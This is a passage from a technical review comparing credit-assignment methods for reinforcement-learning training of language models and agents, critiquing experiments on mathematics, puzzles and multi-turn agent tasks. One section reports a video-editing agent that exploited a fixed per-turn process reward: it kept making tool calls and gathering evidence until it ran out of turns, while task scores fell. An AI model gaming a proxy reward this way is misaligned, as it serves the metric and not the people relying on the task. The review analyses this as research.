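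To test whether the tokens OAR ranks as influential affect the answer, the researchers took 500 sampled solutions. In the correct ones, they replaced a single token with the model's second choice and let the model finish the solution, always taking its most probable next token. If the answer became wrong, they counted the original token as causal. OAR's highest-ranked tokens included far more causal tokens than those ranked highest by the model's uncertainty, and OAR-P did better than OAR-G.

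This test is a useful check because it lets the text change, whereas the ranking comes from masking a token in fixed text. But a single continuation after a single alternative is a crude measure of causation. The model might otherwise have produced a third option, or it may recover from the second one half the time. Masking also misses some early decisions. If a solution computes a value and repeats it three lines later, masking the first mention may hardly affect the answer, because the later text still contains the value.

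In the update phase, OAR-P took 4.2 times as long per token as GRPO, and OAR-G took 1.4 times as long. GRPO did not get the same extra time in the comparison. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. OAR-P needs one pass per token, and each pass gets longer with the response, so a 20,000-token solution would take at least 400 times as much computation as a 1,000-token one. OAR-G avoids most of that computation, but these experiments do not show whether its rankings remain reliable over 20,000 tokens.

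### Uncertain tokens and sampled segments

Choosing tokens by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, takes less computation. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in the update. Compared with using all tokens, accuracy was about the same for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025.

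Training can, unsurprisingly, leave out most tokens, because near-certain tokens get almost no push even under uniform credit. Choosing tokens by entropy also has a theoretical advantage over OAR. Entropy depends only on the text before the token, so the pushes towards the possible next words still cancel, and irrelevant words gain no credit on average. However, the method does not identify which uncertain tokens mattered.

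That may be why entropy did less well in the OAR comparison, where it improved on uniform credit by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The researchers added an entropy bonus to each token's advantage and kept all the tokens in the update, so their result is not a replication of the 20% experiment. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* points out that such a bonus also makes the total update larger for long responses with many uncertain tokens.

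*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates credit for segments longer than a token but shorter than a full response. Like VinePPO, it samples continuations, but from the boundaries between segments instead of reasoning steps. With short solutions, it beat PPO and GRPO by 6 to 12 points on GSM8K. With a model that writes long solutions, it beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points on MATH500 when answers were limited to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. This second result is harder to interpret, because a model that learns to finish sooner also scores higher under those limits. Both sets of gains are much larger than OAR's. Sampled continuations measure whether a segment raised or lowered the chance of success, which neither entropy nor influence on the answer can do.

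### Shuffled credit and larger groups

Shi and colleagues tested CompPO, their method with a discount that varies from token to token, using controls that are stricter than random weights because they reuse the method's own discounts. One control shuffled the discounts. Another replaced them with the average discount for each twentieth of a response, which keeps any general difference between early and late tokens but removes everything specific to a particular solution.

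| Discounts, all with CompPO's value network | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| The same for every token | 56.4 |
| CompPO's own, shuffled | 58.7 |
| Average for the position in the response | 59.7 |
| CompPO's own | 61.4 |

Of the 5.0 points between the first and last rows, only 1.7 depend on matching the discount to the individual solution. The 95% interval for that difference across paired runs was 1.5 to 1.8, so it is unlikely to be chance. Shuffled discounts gained 2.3 points over a constant one, which is odd because OAR's random weights gained nothing. Shuffling also changes how CompPO's value network combines its two predictions, so the benefit may not come from token credit. Comparing CompPO only with a constant discount would have overstated the value of accurate credit about threefold.

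The comparison with GRPO is well controlled in some respects. Shi and colleagues tried the same nine combinations of learning rate and KL penalty for both methods, then ran each method's best combination five times. Every CompPO run beat every GRPO run on 500 held-out problems.

But GRPO had only four responses to each of four problems per update, whereas GLM-5's developers used groups of 32. When Shi and colleagues gave GRPO eight responses to each of eight problems, its accuracy on the held-out problems rose from 53.8% to 56.2%. Its average on seven outside benchmarks rose from 57.5% to 60.2%. CompPO averaged 61.7%, so the gap fell from about 4.3 points to 1.5. They ran this larger version only once.

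The theory of noise predicts this result, because using four times as many responses halves the noise in the average update and leaves less for accurate credit to remove. The measured value of explicit credit therefore depends on how many responses the baseline gets. CompPO still used a quarter as many responses as the larger GRPO run, but whether it used less computing is unknown because the researchers did not record running time.

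On the outside benchmarks, GRPO with small groups ended slightly below the untrained model's 58.2%, even though it had gained 11 points on the held-out problems. Most of CompPO's lead on the outside benchmarks was therefore over a baseline that had not improved. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, GRPO raised the untrained model's score from 31.1% to 39.0%, and CompPO raised it to 42.8%.

### Step scores spread over tokens

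Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, report larger gains, but their method, P2T, brings in outside information. It starts from an existing process reward model. P2T then estimates how much each token influenced its step's score, again from a gradient, and adds a token reward to GRPO's usual advantage:

$$\tilde A_t = \hat A + R_s\,(1 + \eta\, w_t).$$

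Here $R_s$ is the score of the step that contains the token, $w_t$ is the token's share of the total influence within that step, and $\eta$ is normally 0.5. If a step scores 0.8 and one token has half the influence, that token gets a reward of 1.0, and a token with no influence gets 0.8.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 48.0% with outcome rewards alone, 50.6% when every token also got its step's score, and 53.8% with P2T, which divides credit within steps. Wu and colleagues conclude that this division contributed 3.2 points of the 5.8-point gain, more than the step scores did.

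That is surprising, because the division changes the rewards very little. The shares within a step add up to 1, so the average token in a 50-token step has a share of 2% and gets a bonus worth 1% of the step's score. Even a token with a fifth of the influence gets only 10% more than the step's ordinary score. Raising $\eta$ from 0 to 0.25 added 2.9 points of accuracy, but varying it from 0.25 to 1 moved accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. If the bonuses caused the gain, one would expect quadrupling them to make more difference.

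The comparison also lacks a control that assigns shares at random, which would show whether the gain depends on finding the right tokens. One result suggests that it might not. A version of P2T that used the gradient's sign, which indicates whether a token raised or lowered the step's score, reached 52.6%, less than the version that ignored the sign. Wu and colleagues suspect that the positive and negative terms were out of balance. Repeat runs would be the simplest way to find out how much of the 3.2 points is real.

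Wu and colleagues found that P2T helped most where outcome training had made little progress. GRPO alone raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 48.8% to 50.4%, while GRPO with P2T raised it to 57.2%. They also used P2T to continue training DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which its developers had already trained extensively with outcome rewards, on the same problems. Its accuracy rose by 6.8 points on AIME 2024 and 12.1 on MinervaMath.

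They attribute these gains largely to finer credit assignment, since the problems were not new. There are at least two other explanations. The step scorer has seven billion parameters and was trained to recognise good reasoning, so a 1.5-billion-parameter policy can learn things from it that it would not learn from the answers alone. P2T also provides a signal when all eight responses to a problem succeed or all eight fail, which GRPO alone does not. Both effects should be strongest in a model that has stopped learning from outcome rewards. The gains reported for DeepScaleR are measured against the model before the extra training, so they do not show what more GRPO would have achieved.

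The choice of scorer mattered nearly as much as the choice of method. With another process reward model as the scorer, P2T reached only 50.0%, which was lower than the result from using the best scorer's step scores undivided.

A separate comparison in the same paper is better evidence about credit assignment alone. It includes PRIME, which learns token rewards during training from outcome labels, and SPRO, which derives them from the policy's own probabilities relative to a reference model. Neither needs human step labels or an existing step scorer. With the same 7B starting model and the same mathematics and coding problems, GRPO averaged 33.5%, PRIME 36.0%, SPRO 38.4% and P2T 40.7%. SPRO's lead of nearly five points over GRPO suggests that finer credit can help considerably even without that extra information. P2T, which does use it, scored 2.3 points higher than SPRO.

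### Seeds, compute and controls

Zhang proposes a reporting checklist for research on credit assignment. It requires a baseline that uses one score per response and the same base model, trained with the same compute or with the difference in compute stated. It recommends confidence intervals or at least three random seeds, and an experiment that isolates the credit component. The table shows how the three methods examined most closely here compare with those standards.

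| Method | Repeat runs | Compute compared with GRPO | Test of the credit signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAR | None reported | Extra update time measured but not matched | Random weights |
| CompPO | Five per method, but one for the larger GRPO | Running time not recorded | Shuffled and position-only discounts |
| P2T | None reported | Training steps compared, but not total compute | Undivided step scores, but no random shares |

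Zhang only recommends repeat runs and tests with random or shuffled credit, but both are crucial for this question. A two-point gain is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation without repeat runs. It is also hard to know whether the method found the important tokens or just changed the updates in a helpful way unless random or shuffled credit is tested as a comparison.

Unmatched compute affects the practical conclusion more than the scientific one. OAR can identify useful tokens even if it is slow, but a developer would want to know whether using the same compute for larger groups would have helped as much. With one small model, P2T reached GRPO's best accuracy on AIME 2025 in a quarter to a third of the training steps, but each step also required a forward and backward pass through a 7B scorer.

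### When no sampled answer is correct

All these experiments used models that could already solve some of the training problems. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked whether finer credit assignment can help a model that never succeeds. They used a search puzzle instead of mathematics because they could adjust its difficulty precisely and it requires no outside knowledge. The model is given a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path in the hard version, which has ten branches of ten nodes each.

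A model trained with uniform credit cannot learn from this, since every advantage is 0. VinePPO failed too. No continuation succeeded, so every change in success rate was 0. Neither sampling more continuations nor training for about five times as long helped. A method that rewards variety among the responses also failed.

Prakash and Buvanesh then tried Rewarding Progress, a method in which a different model completes the partial solutions, so its success rate can change even if the policy's cannot. They used two models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. About half or more of the steps now had non-zero credit, but the policy still never solved a puzzle, and its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers think the helper models were too different from the policy. A step that helps a capable model finish may be useless to a model that cannot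 carry out the rest of the plan.

The model learned to solve the hard puzzles when the researchers added an equal number of medium puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, to the training data. Each response received one score, and every token in it got the same credit. Training could reinforce the model's successes on the medium puzzles, and the search procedure carried over to the hard ones. One of the helper models, trained only on the medium puzzles, solved 65% of the hard ones.

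Training on puzzles that were too easy did not help, because the model learned methods that fail on the hard version. With two branches of five nodes, it learned to check two branches and then answer. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. But the researchers did not have to identify the right difficulty in advance, because training on a mixture of all four kinds also worked.

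The same study shows why the apparent value of finer credit can vary so much between experiments. On a small version with three branches of three nodes, the model solved about 20% of the puzzles before training. Every method then learned the task, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than uniform credit, though each update took longer. The experiment used one small model and an artificial task, so Rewarding Progress may not fail on mathematics as it did here. VinePPO, however, should fail on any task where neither full attempts nor continuations ever succeed.

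## Experiments on long tasks with many turns

An agent's episode alternates between the model's text and replies from tools, web pages or programs. Zhang says episodes usually last from 10 to more than 100 turns, so one final score gives less information about any single decision.

In a mathematics solution, a token's advantage equals the change in the expected score. When a tool replies unpredictably, part of that change is luck. Suppose an agent with a 0.5 chance of success runs a search. Half the time it finds a useful page and its chance rises to 0.8, and half the time it finds a dead link and its chance drops to 0.3. The change is 0.3 or −0.2, but the advantage of searching is the average of the two, 0.05. Uniform credit is still correct on average, but training needs more episodes to average out this extra luck.

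Success is also rarer on long tasks, because one bad turn can ruin an otherwise sound episode. More groups therefore contain no successful episodes, and GRPO gets no training signal from them.

### Outcome and process rewards in video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared assigning credit to whole episodes, to turns and to tokens on the same tasks. They built 797 trailer-editing tasks from 49 films, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 of them for 50 updates, and tested it on the other 81, from six films not used in training. The tasks follow the stages of a human editor's work. In Content Selection the agent picks shots, in Narrative Sequencing it puts shuffled shots in order, and in Rough Cut it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut it adds dialogue, music and transitions and renders the result. After outcome-only training,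 agents averaged 65 turns on Fine Cut and 32 to 38 on the other types.

Each finished edit gets an outcome score between 0 and 1. A program scores Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing against the released trailer. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, determines part of the Rough Cut score and all of the Fine Cut score.

The baseline was outcome-only GRPO. Two further runs added a process reward from another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored each turn as 1, 0 or −1. Zhao and colleagues averaged three such judgments into $r_{i,t}$ and compared the result with the scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the task:

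$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here λ is the weight of the process reward and is unrelated to the λ in GAE. One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout. The other started from the first run's model at update 20, lowered λ to zero by update 30, and used only outcome rewards from then on.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks | Episodes that ran out of budget, % |
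|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3 |
| Fixed process reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1 |
| Decayed process reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2 |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 | 1.5 |
| Self-distillation, suggestions for each turn | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.0 |

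The 0.46 can be calculated from the overall score and the number of tasks of each type. Outcome-only training improved scores on every task type, but by only 0.05 on Fine Cut, compared with at least 0.15 on the others. Training with the fixed process reward did better than outcome-only training on Fine Cut but worse on every other task type. Training with the decayed process reward gave the best overall score, and nearly nine-tenths of its lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut.

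That lead comes from 26 Fine Cut tasks from six films and one training run per method. Zhao and colleagues evaluated each final model four times, which reduces sampling noise but does not show how much results would vary between training runs. They also chose when to lower the weight after seeing the fixed run's reward curves, so the schedule may not suit another run. Because related Gemini models supplied both the process reward and the Fine Cut score, some of the gain could reflect the models' shared preferences about editing.

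### How the agent exploited the fixed process reward

At first the process reward encouraged the agent to look at the footage and use its tools, and task scores rose. After about update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome score fell. The agent went on gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or context before committing to an edit. By the end it made 166 tool calls per episode, compared with 52 under outcome-only training. It averaged 70 to 85 turns even on the shorter types of task, where the limit was 100. Its Content Selection score of 0.482 was about what an agent would get by selecting every candidate shot.

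The scoring rules suggest how this could happen. A turn scored 1 if it produced new information relevant to the task, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advanced the task. Routine file operations scored 0. Suppose that at turn 30 four of eight attempts inspect new footage and score 1, while the other four save a file and score 0. With λ at 0.5, each inspection gains 0.47 in advantage and each save loses 0.47, however the episodes end. The process term also counts only the current turn's score, so it does not penalise an agent for using up a turn it will need later.

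This could have happened even if the judge made no mistakes. A seventieth look at the footage may well reveal something new and still lower the chance of finishing the task. Simply adding up step rewards has the same weakness.

Lowering the weight to zero removed most of the problem, but the agent kept some habits it had learned. It still made 100 tool calls per episode and viewed about 130 images, compared with 84 under outcome-only training. Since those habits came with better Fine Cut scores, the early process reward may have helped mainly by getting the agent to try things that outcome rewards could later reinforce.

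### Why self-distillation failed

On-policy self-distillation gave the most fine-grained signal in the experiment, with a target at every token. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model from before training, and it was given extra information. The student was trained to match the teacher's predictions without that information, which was the reference answer in one version and turn-by-turn suggestions from Gemini 3.8 Flash in the other. Neither version used a reward.

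When the teacher was given reference answers, it hardly disagreed with the student, and the model barely changed. Nearly half of their total disagreement, measured by KL divergence, came from 5% of the turns. Averaging the loss over all tokens may have weakened the training signal from those turns. A reference answer also doesn't show how to find the answer from the footage, so having it may not have made the teacher much better at choosing the next action.

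With suggestions for each turn, the average disagreement was 15 times larger and the model collapsed. Its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, its episodes shrank from 42 turns to 12, and it looked at no images in over a third of episodes. Zhao and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but a likely explanation is that the teacher needed little reasoning because it had the suggestions, and the student learned to skip the reasoning even though it had no suggestions. The gradients in this run were also large enough to be clipped in 22 of the 50 updates.

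The self-distillation runs sampled one episode per task and the GRPO runs sampled eight, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven. But the amount of text cannot explain why one version of self-distillation stayed near the untrained model's score while the other fell almost to zero. The teacher's targets measured agreement with a better-informed model, which had little to do with success. Across 800 training episodes in each run, the correlation between disagreement and outcome was −0.17 with reference answers and −0.01 with suggestions.

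### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

Feng and colleagues introduced group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO) in 2025 to assign credit to individual turns using the episodes already sampled for GRPO. The method finds points where several attempts reached the same environment state and compares the returns that followed. For example, four attempts at a shopping task might reach the same results page. If the two that open one product succeed and the two that open another fail, GiGPO assigns separate credit to the choice of product. It can make this comparison even when the attempts reached the page by different routes, whereas GRPO can do so only where attempts share all their text up to that point. GiGPO cannot make these comparisons if states do not recur.

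*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that such comparisons are unreliable when groups are small. In a group of eight attempts, perhaps two or three pass through a given state, so one lucky outcome can determine which action looks better.

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from GiGPO over GRPO in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two small Qwen3.5 models on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and a set of questions that require searching. The 2B model's average success rate was 55.5% with GiGPO and 54.1% with GRPO, while the 4B model's was 59.9% with GiGPO and 60.1% with GRPO. GiGPO was a baseline in a paper about a rival method, so GiGPO's inventors might have tuned it better.

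### ProCredit: rerunning the acceptance tests

Some environments can measure progress directly. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across simulated phone and computer applications, runs tests on the final state to determine success. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run the same tests after every turn during training and reward each turn for the change in the fraction passed.

The paper's example is a request to move a wake-up alarm and turn off two others, with one test for each change. At the weight used, passing all three tests adds 0.5 to the reward of 1 for success. An agent that moves the alarm but turns off only one of the others fails the task and earns 0.33, while an agent that only reads the list of alarms earns nothing. An agent that undoes a correct change loses the reward for it, so it cannot collect rewards by repeating itself. The judge in the video-editing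 study could also penalise repetition, but only when the same command gave matching output three turns in a row.

ProCredit adds two advantages together. The first compares an attempt's total score with those of other attempts, as in GRPO. The second compares the reward from a given turn onward with its average over all turns of all attempts. A turn that passes a new test therefore gets more credit than the next turn, by exactly the reward it earned. The credit is still approximate, because a pointless query just before a useful action gets the same credit as the action when the reward from each turn onward is the same.

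Ma and colleagues trained each method three times at three model sizes. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld's normal test set, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Credit | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |
| Outcome and final progress, same credit for every turn | 65.4 ± 4.1 | 74.8 ± 2.5 | 76.4 ± 1.4 |
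| ProCredit, by turn | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| ProCredit, spread over tokens | 63.2 ± 3.7 | 74.6 ± 4.8 | 78.5 ± 3.6 |

An episode gets the same total score in the second and third rows. Adding progress to that total did not reliably help, while crediting it to particular turns added 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 points. This is good evidence that the distribution of credit matters on agent tasks. But ProCredit's lead over the best outcome-only method was smaller, and fell from 4.1 points at 4B to 0.2 at 35B. Ma and colleagues think progress rewards help larger models less because those models fail less often.

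Turn-level credit beat token-level credit by 8.3 points at 4B and 3.6 at 9B, with almost no gap at 35B. The gap at 9B is close to what chance could produce with three runs. The token-level version was also crude, because it reduced the credit steadily through each turn and gave the last tokens none of the reward for that turn's progress. Agents usually reason first and call the tool at the end, so the tool call got the least credit for what it achieved. The result therefore counts more against this way of assigning credit than against token-level credit in general.

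Discounting had a larger effect than the choice between turns and tokens. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, only about 14% of the final reward reaches the first turn of a 40-turn episode, and among successful attempts the shortest gets the most credit. Agents learned to take fewer turns and lost accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks. Removing the discount raised ProCredit's results by about 3, 10 and 13 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The discount also explains most of GiGPO's poor results in these experiments. At 35B, GiGPO with progress rewards completed 57.0% of tasks with the discount and 74.4% without it. These results don't support Lambert's suggestion that discounting may be useful again for agents.

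### ProVer and evidence-based credit

When no test can measure partial progress, an experimenter can estimate it by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does in mathematics, but running an agent many times from every turn takes a lot of compute. ProVer, the method of Jung and colleagues, samples continuations from only two points. A judge model compares one successful attempt with the failed ones and picks a segment of at most four turns that may explain the different outcomes. ProVer restores the environment to its state just before and just after the segment, and the current policy finishes the task eight times from each state. If the success rate is higher after the segment, ProVer adds the increase to the advantage of the segment's tokens.

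Average success rose from 54.1% to 59.4% with the 2B model and from 60.1% to 64.4% with the 4B model. GRPO with the same number of extra episodes averaged 53.6% and 59.8%, so the extra sampling alone did not produce the gain. Choosing segments at random averaged 59.7% with the 4B model, about the same as GRPO, so it mattered which segments received credit. Using a judge's verdicts directly as credit, as CriticSearch does, averaged 54.3% and 62.3%, which suggests that checking the judge against actual outcomes helped.

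Jung and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring negative differences biases the credit. If a segment has no effect and the policy succeeds half the time whether it continues from before or after the segment, chance alone gives the segment an average bonus of about 0.1. The reported variation is across three evaluations of each trained model and does not include variation between training runs.

*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) trains question-answering agents with extra credit for searches that bring in new evidence. With a 3B model, the two versions of this method answered 38.1% and 38.2% of questions exactly right, compared with 37.2% for outcome-only GRPO. This gain of about one point is small compared with the variation between runs that Ma and colleagues measured on AppWorld.

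Its ablations had larger effects. Crediting only the words of the search query, and not the reasoning before it, lowered the result to 35.3%. Spreading the search credit over the whole episode gave 36.4%. The query-only version gave the beginning of the turn no credit, much as ProCredit's token version gave the end too little. Crediting the reasoning and the action together worked better in both cases, probably because the agent decides what to do while it reasons.

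### The case for more exploration

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome rewards can be enough on long tasks and that earlier failures came from sampling too little. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $n$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and an 81% chance in 32. Researchers who sampled only a few attempts per task concluded that the hardest tasks were harmful and dropped them, or added denser rewards. Pu and colleagues kept the hard tasks and sampled 32 attempts at each.

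In one experiment, Qwen3-14B was trained on 90 AppWorld tasks with a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. Each of the 90 updates used 2,880 new episodes of up to 50 turns, with a KL penalty. On the normal test set, with up to 100 turns, the completion rate rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. On a harder set, which includes applications absent from training, it rose from 19.7% to 66.1%. Training on the same principles, with groups of 16, raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, from 31.3% to 47.9%.

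Pu and colleagues then retrained the AppWorld model with one setting changed at a time.

| Change | Effect on tasks completed, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch of episodes | −17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No KL penalty | −7.0 |
| No tasks from the hardest tier | −6.0 |
| Equal loss weight per episode instead of per token | −5.4 |
| Reward for the fraction of tests passed | −1.8 |

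The groups of eight also used a quarter as many episodes in total, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of exploring each task more widely from the effect of more data. Training four times as long with groups of eight would have been a fairer control. Each setting had one run, and the largest loss is surprising because many successful pipelines make more than one update per batch. Some of these differences may come from unstable training.

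The last row doesn't test turn-level credit either, because rewarding the fraction of tests passed changes the score for the whole episode. Ma and colleagues also found that this gave no reliable benefit, but they found a benefit from crediting progress to the turn where it occurred, which Pu and colleagues did not try. The results are therefore compatible. Outcome rewards can train a strong agent, and turn-level credit might still train one with fewer episodes.

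The KL penalty prevented a different failure, in which the model's choices became much less varied after about 70 updates and its development score stopped improving. *RAGEN* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early study of multi-turn training, reported a related collapse and called it the echo trap. Its agents settled into repetitive reasoning, scores within a group stopped varying, and the gradients then spiked. Pu and colleagues prevented the loss of variety while keeping one score per episode, so such a collapse is weak evidence that agents need finer credit assignment.

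### Length, rare success and exploration

Outcome-only training worked well on AppWorld, where agents take dozens of turns, so length alone does not explain why it falls short elsewhere. In the video-editing study, Fine Cut was the longest type of task, but it also had the lowest starting score and was graded entirely on a judge's opinion. In addition, the process judge rated 36% of the untrained agent's Fine Cut turns as harmful and 17% as useful, whereas useful turns far outnumbered harmful ones on the other types. Uniform credit is noisiest when an episode contains many turns of both kinds, so this mixture is a plausible cause, though the evidence for it comes from the same judge that supplied the process reward.

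The rarity of success matters most when an agent never succeeds, as in the graph puzzles of Prakash and Buvanesh, but it explains the other results less well. During ProCredit's training, attempts still differed in how much progress they made in 55% of the 4B model's groups without a success, yet adding that progress to the total score did not reliably help.

Limited sampling has better support. Outcome-only training in the video-editing study used 6,400 episodes, and Jung and colleagues' standard GRPO runs used 12,800. Pu and colleagues used about 259,000. Most of the evidence for turn-level credit on agent tasks thus comes from small training runs, where noise is greatest and better credit can remove the most of it. In mathematics, CompPO's lead over GRPO shrank by about two-thirds when GRPO used larger groups. Jung and colleagues' control with extra episodes does not settle whether the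 same would happen on agent tasks, because it enlarged the groups only from 8 to at most 12.

A developer may still prefer turn-level credit, since sampling an episode that runs software for 50 turns takes a lot of time and compute. Training with and without turn-level credit at several group sizes, up to the 32 that Pu and colleagues used, would separate the explanations by showing whether the gap closes as the groups grow.

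## Reports of unintended effects on tokens that did not earn the reward

Larger groups of responses reduce the noise in uniform credit, but each update still uses a limited number, so some tokens still receive credit they did not earn. Researchers have reported side effects on correct steps, response length and reasoning text, sometimes while the score was still rising. Some of these effects come from how the algorithm divides the reward among tokens, while others would occur even with perfect credit assignment because the reward is incomplete.

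### Correct steps in failed responses

Under uniform credit, training on a failed response lowers the probability of all its tokens, including those in correct steps. If successful responses begin with the same step in the same words, their credit can offset this penalty. But responses usually word the same step differently, so the credit and the penalty may fall on different tokens.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalising incorrect responses affects correct ones. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect responses. For each question, they started from the original model, made one GRPO update and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. This log-probability often rose only slightly, and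 with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell for a significant share of the questions. They call both effects lazy likelihood displacement.

Setting all negative advantages to zero usually made the log-probabilities of correct responses rise much more, so the penalties on failed responses had been limiting that rise. The log-probabilities rose least on questions where a failed response was nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. Exact token-level credit would penalise only the mistake or the formatting, not the sound reasoning.

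They trace the effect to shared parameters, as Cheng and colleagues did for the cancellation between winning and losing responses. Penalising a token in a failed response lowers the probability of a correct response most when the model's internal states and prediction errors at that token are similar to those in the correct response. The proposed fix, NTHR, estimates this effect for every token in a failed response and reduces the penalty on tokens where it is large.

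One example question is how many primes below 30 are also odd. A failed response lists the primes correctly but ends its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. NTHR picks out words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which also belong in a correct solution.

In the single-update test, NTHR raised the log-probability of correct responses more than GRPO did on every question. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly, so the choice of tokens mattered. However, NTHR measures a token's similarity to correct responses, not its contribution to the score, so it could also spare a wrong step that closely resembles a right one.

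The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after full training.

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

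NTHR did better every time, but the averages give a lot of weight to two small competition tests, AIME and AMC. With the 3B model, the entire gain comes from one more correct answer on AIME and five more on AMC, while the combined result on the three larger benchmarks fell. The evidence that NTHR protects correct responses within one update is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a better model.

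Raising the log-probability of correct responses does not necessarily raise the success rate. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without penalties for failed responses lowered its average accuracy from 41.1% to 39.8%. Failed responses evidently provide useful information, even though penalising them limits how much the log-probability of some correct responses rises.

The displacement is probably due to noise and not to a systematic error in uniform credit. For a given question $x$, the success rate and the average log-probability of correct responses are related by

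$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big].$$

A small enough step along the true policy gradient for that question raises the left-hand side, so it must also raise the average log-probability of correct responses. The average can fall when the gradient is estimated from only eight responses or the step is too large. Larger groups of responses should therefore reduce the problem without any token-level credit.

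### Collapse in search agents

The problem may be more serious for agents. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that learned to answer questions using a search engine. With ordinary GRPO and a score for the final answer, training collapsed within 300 steps for all four models.

In the most closely examined run, the log-probability of correct responses hardly changed at first. Between about steps 60 and 120, it declined slowly while the reward kept rising. It then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a search that returned the same documents as a successful attempt. Over the same period, the probability of the first search fell faster than that of the action after it, as one would expect if penalties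 for later mistakes were also being applied to good searches.

The proposed fix, LLDS, adds a loss term when an update lowers the total probability of an action in a response with a zero or positive advantage. The term applies only to the tokens in that action that became less likely. Training remained stable at the chosen strength, but at a twentieth of that strength it collapsed around step 220 instead of 200.

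Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 33.6% to 44.1% with the 3B instruction-tuned model, and from 35.0% to 48.0% with the 7B base model. The GRPO figures come from the best checkpoints before collapse, so part of the improvement may come from training for longer.

LLDS still gives every token of a failed attempt the same negative advantage, so it is not explicit credit assignment. It protects good searches only through successful attempts that contain similar ones, and training became stable without anyone identifying the correct steps in failed attempts. LLDS also limits how far the policy can move, which could stabilise training for other reasons, so its success does not prove that penalising correct steps started the collapse.

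### Dividing the loss by response length

A reward model that gives higher scores to long answers leads to padding even if each token receives exactly the credit it earned, so the reward is the cause. GRPO's original rule for averaging the loss can also make responses longer, even if the reward does not depend on length.

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which teaches the model to ramble after a mistake. Suppose a solution contains a fatal error, and the model is equally likely to stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000. The solution fails either way, with an advantage of −0.5. If every token received the full −0.5, the updates to the two options would cancel on average. Dividing by length instead gives the choice to stop −0.005 and the choice to continue only −0.0005, so the model learns to continue. When a solution is certain to succeed, the signs reverse and the model learns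 to stop early. Both options earn the same reward in each case, so the bias comes from how the algorithm weights tokens.

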